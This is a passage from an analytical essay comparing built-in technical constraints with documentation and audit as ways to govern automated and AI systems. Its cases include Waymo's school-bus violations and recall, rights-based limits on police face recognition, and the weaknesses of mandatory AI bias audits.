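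Their design also tracks how thoroughly people have checked the oracle's judgements in similar situations. If they have checked too few, the system refuses to act or asks a person, even when the oracle is confident. That would help with drift, where a network can be confidently wrong. The researchers have published working code and tried it in two demonstration settings, but they acknowledge that they don't yet have evidence for all its intended uses.

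### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, and stay stopped. This rule is easier than most traffic rules to turn into a predicate, but Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly in the autumn of 2025.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software had long contained a feature that keeps cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. After the update, it sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature itself hadn't changed, so engineers who tested only what was new might easily have missed the problem.

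NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. It recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December, when every car already had the update. The company reported no collisions.

The Austin school district thought the fix had already failed. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one violation, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school.

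Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the 19 recordings end on 14 November, three days before the last cars received the update. More worryingly, Waymo linked only 12 citations in the recall report to the fault it had found, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations probably had another cause, or one that the company had not identified.

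Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend its service near schools and said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. In early December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours around seven buses that the district provided. Two or three more violations followed, according to an Austin official quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the total was 24. Such a short test could hardly have ruled out further violations. Even 100 trials without a mistake would show only, by the same arithmetic as before, that the cars fail less than about 3% of the time.

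The violation on 12 January 2026 happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus while three human drivers went past. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

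The November update concerned the car's own decision to move on, so it couldn't have prevented this. A separate constraint might have prevented it by keeping the car stationary whenever the cameras detected an extended stop arm, without letting a remote worker override the constraint. That constraint would still depend on a neural network to detect the stop arm, and a car that mistook a roadside sign for a stop arm might wait there indefinitely.

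NHTSA opened a second investigation on 6 November 2026 to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it identified took place after 17 November 2025, when every car already had the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true if the later incidents were mainly in the winter.

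The formula for failure-free running gives an idea of how much that clean record is worth. Austin's lawyers had counted an average of 1.5 violations a week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen by at least 90%, to 0.15 a week, Waymo would need

$$\frac{3}{0.15} = 20 \text{ weeks}$$

of school without a violation, assuming that its cars meet buses as often as before. Without the summer holidays, the period from the end of March to early November contains roughly that many. So the record is fairly good evidence of a large improvement, with the reservation that a citation requires somebody to notice. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, but a violation beside a bus without cameras may leave no trace outside Waymo's own data. If the company changed the software again during those months, the 20 weeks also don't belong to a single version.

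Waymo handled another fault more cautiously. In 2026, it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. It had no finished remedy, so it restricted where and in what weather the cars could operate, according to an NHTSA recall notice. A similar restriction in Austin during school travel hours would have cost the company some fares, but it would have protected the students until it was clear whether the update worked.

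## What can documentation and audit do that a constraint cannot?

No constraint in Waymo's cars stopped them from illegally passing school buses in Austin. The school district found the violations by comparing footage from cameras on its buses with Texas law. This was an audit in the broad sense, and it found a fault that the cars' own software had missed. Documentation, such as a risk assessment or a note on why engineers chose a limit, records what the makers expected so that other people can check whether they were right.

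| | Constraint | Documentation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before or during an action | Before use, and whenever someone updates it | Before release, or after many actions |
| What it can detect | Conditions that sensors can measure at that moment | Nothing by itself | Patterns across many actions, and mistakes in the rule |
| Who can challenge it | Whoever has authority to change the setting | Anyone who can get a copy | The firm, regulators, and the public if someone publishes the results |
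| How it fails | It applies a wrong rule or reading every time | Nobody follows it or keeps it up to date | It comes late, misses cases or changes nothing |
| What it costs | Engineering, and needless stops | Staff time | Skilled reviewers and access to data |

### Timing, errors and costs

An audit before release can prevent an injury from the warehouse arm if the fault that would cause it shows up in testing. In other cases, only the constraint can protect the first person who steps in front of the arm.

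The constraint reacts only to what engineers chose to measure. Suppose the arm's file records an assumption that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, but the scanner's log records people jogging past at 3. At that speed, the protective distance of 1.09 metres is too short, but the relay trips each time, so nothing seems wrong. An auditor who compares the file with the log will find the mistake before someone jogs straight at the arm. A worker can also dispute the assumed speed if the firm shows her the file.

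Audits also miss violations. If one movement in 1,000 breaks a rule and an auditor reads 500 log entries at random, the chance of finding no violation is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. A program can check every entry, as it does with SARC's audit trail, but only against rules that somebody has turned into predicates.

A faulty document usually does damage more slowly than a faulty constraint, which repeats the same error. MCAS, for example, pushed the nose of the Lion Air aircraft down more than twenty times. By contrast, if the firm moves the arm from a quiet corner to a spot next to a busy aisle and nobody updates the risk assessment, the next engineer may rely on the old description.

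In the earlier example of a scanner with 36 false alarms an hour, the constraint kept the arm idle for 12 minutes of every hour. Documentation and audit leave the arm running, but they take up the time of people who are hard to hire.

### Rights as limits on a system

Niazi, Hassani and Lee (2026), in *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems*, try to combine all of these methods. They focus on public authorities that use AI on people, for example to recognise faces in the street, check travellers at a border or confirm who may collect a welfare benefit. They treat these as cyber-physical systems because sensors measure people, software infers who they are or what risk they pose, and an officer or a barrier acts on the result. The term fits cameras and border gates well, but it is a stretch for welfare benefits, because refusing one does not operate any machinery.

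In the Risk–Rights–Rules proposal, rights set boundaries that the system may not cross, however much speed or accuracy it would gain. Risk management deals with the uncertainty that remains inside those boundaries. Rules are the laws, contracts and oversight powers that let somebody enforce them.

The boundaries apply at each stage of the system. Limits on sensing cover where and when cameras may scan people and whom the authority may look for. Limits on inference require testing error rates for different groups and checking whether the software is getting worse. Limits on action set the conditions that must hold before anyone stops, searches or refuses a person. In the paper's notation, $C_r(x_t)$ is the set of rights constraints that must hold when the system is in state $x_t$, and an action $u_t$ is unsafe if any of them is unmet when the system takes it.

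Niazi and colleagues use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, to find the unsafe actions. The analyst first identifies the controller, the process it controls, the feedback it receives and the constraints on what it may do, then asks how each of the controller's actions could be unsafe. The examples below apply the method to street cameras.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
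|---|---|
| The system takes it when it should not | Software alerts an officer to someone who is not lawfully on the watchlist |
| The system fails to take it when it should | Nobody checks the match before the officer approaches |
| The timing or duration is wrong | Cameras keep scanning after the authorised period ends |

Finally, the analyst traces each legal duty to a technical constraint and the actions it forbids or limits. A duty with no matching constraint or control counts as a finding.

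### Face recognition in South Wales

In one of the paper's cases, South Wales Police used cameras in public places to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged this, and the Court of Appeal ruled it unlawful in August 2020. Niazi and colleagues emphasise that the police had too much discretion over where to scan and whom to put on the list. More accurate software would not have helped, because the missing limits were on sensing.

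Their account leaves out part of the judgment. The court also found that the police had breached their equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court did not find the software biased, but it expected the police to check. So the case supports audits as well as constraints.

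A constraint could have imposed some of the missing limits. The software could refuse to switch on the cameras unless their location and the time matched a signed authorisation. It could also reject any watchlist entry without a reason and an end date. But it could check only that an officer had entered a reason, not that the reason was good, and an officer in a hurry might choose "person of interest" from a menu for every entry.

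### Enforceable constraints or auditable arguments?

The most constraint-like part of the proposal is a gate between the software's conclusion and any action. If the software's uncertainty is too high, or its surroundings seem to have changed, the gate blocks serious actions, generates an explanation and calls in a person with authority to override the system. If a rights constraint is not met, the gate blocks the action and creates a record that the affected person can use to challenge it. Otherwise, it allows a limited action and logs the justification.

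Engineers could build this gate for conditions such as "the authorisation has not expired". But the paper gives the gate only as pseudocode and reports no working system or test. In the pseudocode, a single line, "violates $C_r(x_t)$", stands for nearly all of the legal work. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to formalise necessity and proportionality without reducing them to a cutoff on a score.

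The rest of the proposal is an assurance case whose top claim is that the deployment respects people's rights. Below that claim are the applicable laws, a strategy for dividing the claim into smaller ones, and the evidence for each. For a system that leads to police stops or extra checks, the paper proposes five items. The division in the table is the author's own.

| What the case must include | What software could enforce | What people must judge |
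|---|---|---|
| Rules on where to scan and whom to list | Cameras stay off outside authorised places and times | Whether the place and the listing are justified |
| A match threshold tied to error tests by group | Nobody changes the threshold without approval | Which differences in error rates are tolerable |
| Conditions for acting on a match, with a log | No alert unless the log contains the conditions | Whether those conditions satisfy the law |
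| Evidence that reviewers can override a match | No action until a reviewer responds | Whether reviewers have the time and authority to disagree |
| Monitoring that can trigger a pause | The pause | How much change is too much |

The proposal therefore mainly produces auditable arguments, some of which contain enforceable constraints. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the assurance case as a structured argument, not formal verification. An assurance case could still have helped in South Wales, because anyone who tried to write one would have had nothing to enter in the first row.

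The paper expects resistance from public agencies that rely on speed. It also expects substantial spending on logging and monitoring, a shortage of people who can judge the evidence, and suppliers who refuse to share data.

### Faults that appear only across many decisions

The proposal also includes a circuit breaker for unequal errors. Let $FP_g$ be the share of people in group $g$ whom the software wrongly matches. The system calculates the largest gap between any two groups,

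$$\Delta = \max_{g,g'}\,|FP_g - FP_{g'}|,$$

and pauses serious actions if $\Delta$ exceeds a tolerance $\tau$. It does the same for missed matches.

The input to this constraint has to come from an audit. Suppose the software wrongly matches 0.1% of people in one group and 0.4% in another. After 500 people from each group have walked past, the expected numbers of false matches are 0.5 and 2, and there is about a 27% chance that the first group has at least as many as the second. After 10,000 people from each group, the expected numbers are 10 and 40, and the difference is clear.

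Missed matches are even harder to count, because a wanted person who walks past unrecognised leaves no record. So testers have to put volunteers on a trial watchlist and send them past the camera.

The tolerance, $\tau$, also needs scrutiny, and Niazi and colleagues give no value for it. In December 2025, the UK Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of software that British police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. A circuit breaker with a tolerance of ten percentage points would not trip, because the largest gap is less than six points, even though the rate for Black people is more than 130 times the rate for white people.

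Looking at a single decision may also not reveal a bad threshold. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 10 are on the watchlist. If the software finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly matches one passer-by in 1,000, it produces about 109 alerts, of which 100 are wrong. A stricter threshold might find 8 of the 10 and wrongly match one in 10,000, which cuts the wrong alerts to about 10 out of 18. Every one of these alerts passed the threshold correctly. Only someone who adds up the results can see that officers are mostly stopping the wrong people, and someone then has to decide whether 10 wrong alerts out of 18 is acceptable.

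Finally, a system can obey every constraint while being used for the wrong purpose. The warehouse firm might start using the arm's safety scanner to time workers' breaks. The arm would move as before, so limits on its movement would not prevent this. An auditor could discover the misuse by comparing the scanner's actual use with its documented purpose.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List, another of the paper's cases, shows why the comparison sometimes needs outside data. The list scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, and police gave some of them extra attention. That attention can lead to more recorded police contacts, which the software may treat as evidence of higher risk. Nobody can detect this loop from one person's score or from the police records alone.

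### A rule that nobody can break

Some legal theorists object to built-in rules even when they work. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) distinguishes rules about what people ought to do from "technological management", which changes what they can do. After a drone sighting closed Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018, some people called for a wider no-fly zone, while others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly there. A pilot can disobey a no-fly zone and argue in court that the flight was justified, but technology that prevents the flight removes that option.

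Brownsword also notes that private companies can impose such measures, and that the amount of public debate beforehand varies widely. DJI decided on its own to impose its flight blocks and later to hand responsibility back to pilots.

*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) explains that turning a rule into code that executes itself removes the separation between passing a law, interpreting it and applying it. These are normally separate steps, and an independent court has the last word on what the law means, but engineers who write the rule as code settle all of these at once. Written law relies on words such as "reasonable", which people can dispute when something unforeseen happens, whereas code needs a fixed meaning in advance and so "freezes the future". Much of the power to interpret the law then passes to the people who design the system.

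The engineer who assumed a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second similarly decided what distance was adequate before any court had considered it. But the objection is weaker for the arm than for the systems that worry Hildebrandt, such as software that stops someone's benefits, because the relay restrains a machine, which has no right to a hearing. A lock that keeps police cameras off outside authorised places restrains the state, which is one purpose of the rule of law. The objection is strongest when a machine enforces a rule against a person, as when a border gate stays shut because the software can't match a traveller's face.

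Even so, people have a stake in whether limits are too weak. A worker who often jogs past the arm has reason to dispute the figure of 1.6 metres per second, but she can do so only if she knows about it. *Invisible Governance Is Not Enough*, a post on the Futurium forum, makes this point about embedded controls in general. It calls for an outside framework through which people can find out who approved a boundary, why, and how to challenge it.

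### Ways to keep a built-in rule open to challenge

Brownsword (2016), in *Technological management and the rule of law*, considers whether the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's principles of legality could apply to technology that replaces rules. Fuller thought that laws should, among other things, be public, clear and reasonably stable. Publishing a machine's thresholds would meet the first requirement. The warehouse could post the protective distance beside the arm, with the assumed walking speed and stopping time, so that workers could measure both. But publishing some rules, such as the approval limit for purchase orders, can help people evade them.

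People also need to be able to test the system. COHUBICOL, a research project led by Hildebrandt, treats this as a precondition for contesting what a system produces, and mentions open-source software as one way to allow it. A published distance of 1.09 metres is of little use to a worker who is not allowed to check whether the arm stops.

A logged override restores some of the choice that a built-in rule removes. A technician could move the arm with a colleague inside the limit to free a trapped sleeve, and record the reason. If the log contains forty overrides a week for the same jam, the firm knows that the rule or the machine needs changing. But an override turns the constraint into a rule that people can break, so it suits cases where the person in danger, or someone helping them, makes the decision.

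An appeal works best when the harm is reversible. Niazi and colleagues propose that the system produce an "adverse action packet" whenever it acts against someone. The packet would contain the decision, its legal basis, the conditions that led to it, the software version, and where to seek review and the deadline for doing so. A traveller could use it to correct a bad match. An appeal by someone the arm has injured can only change the limit for the next person.

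Expiry dates force someone to reconsider a rule. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes digital certificates that permit an AI system to operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. The certificates expire, and a regulator can revoke them after an accident or a change in the law. For the arm, the permission to move should expire rather than the speed limit, because the arm is more dangerous without the limit. Losing that permission could still do harm in a hospital that depends on the system.

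The certificate's rule also shows why someone should check a rule before a machine enforces it. Saparning scores each system on five qualities and approves it only if all five scores reach a minimum. One of the five is risk, which the paper defines as the expected probability and severity of harm, so the rule would reject a system because its risk is too low. A higher score was presumably meant to indicate lower risk, and a careful reader can correct the definition, but software would apply the formula as written.

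### Audits that come late or change nothing

Saparning criticizes AI audits as typically ad hoc, commissioned by the vendor and not binding, but offers no data. Some data comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has since 2023 required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The law also doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit. Hiring software doesn't control physical equipment, but this is one of the few laws with a record of mandatory AI audits.

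Firms that choose and pay their auditors can favour lenient ones. A commissioned report can still be useful. Cruise paid for both investigations of its San Francisco crash, and both were damaging to the company. But they came out after the regulators had acted, and a firm under less pressure might have commissioned a narrower inquiry or kept the result private. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and billing the firm.

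Findings can also arrive late or have no effect. According to *The Guardian*, British police leaders learned in September 2024 that the software for searching custody photographs was biased. They raised the match threshold, which reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. A month later, after forces complained of fewer leads, the leaders reversed the decision. The public learned of the bias more than a year after the police did.

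Records may also show only that a process ran, without showing whether it worked. A log of the Waymo remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus would be complete, because it would include the question, the human decision and the action, even though the oversight failed. Similarly, Waymo's recall report showed that every car had received the November update, but not that the update had solved the problem.

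*Article 14 at runtime*, another Futurium post, argues that a log nobody reads or a queue that flags every event would not count as effective oversight under the AI Act. It calls for a recorded decision on each consequential action that an AI agent attempts. It adds that a record can support a claim of compliance, but somebody still has to judge the claim. In the comments, Remy Wehrung argues that the first question is why the developer gave the agent its permissions at all. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for recording agents' actions, replies that design promises without such records are "governance-by-affidavit". Both are right about the warehouse arm, because an investigator would need the log to find out what the arm did and the design file to find out why it could reach the aisle.

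### How each depends on the other

A constraint can produce much of the evidence that an audit needs. Whenever the arm's scanner trips the relay, the controller can log the person's distance, the arm's speed and the time it took to stop. An auditor can then check the stopping times for signs of worn brakes. The auditor can also look for a blind spot by finding a stretch of floor where people walk every day but the scanner never detects anyone. This requires another source, such as a camera or a morning spent watching, because the log doesn't include people the scanner missed.

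The audit in turn keeps the constraint up to date, provided that its findings lead to changes. Niazi and colleagues warn that a supplier or an official can change policy by adjusting a threshold, without any of the procedure that a change in the law would need. They would require reasons, new evidence and oversight for any such adjustment.

Software can enforce part of that by refusing a new threshold until someone has attached a fresh test of error rates by group, signed the change and published the reason. Under such a rule, British police leaders could still have gone back to the lower threshold in 2024, but they would have had to test it first and publish their reason.
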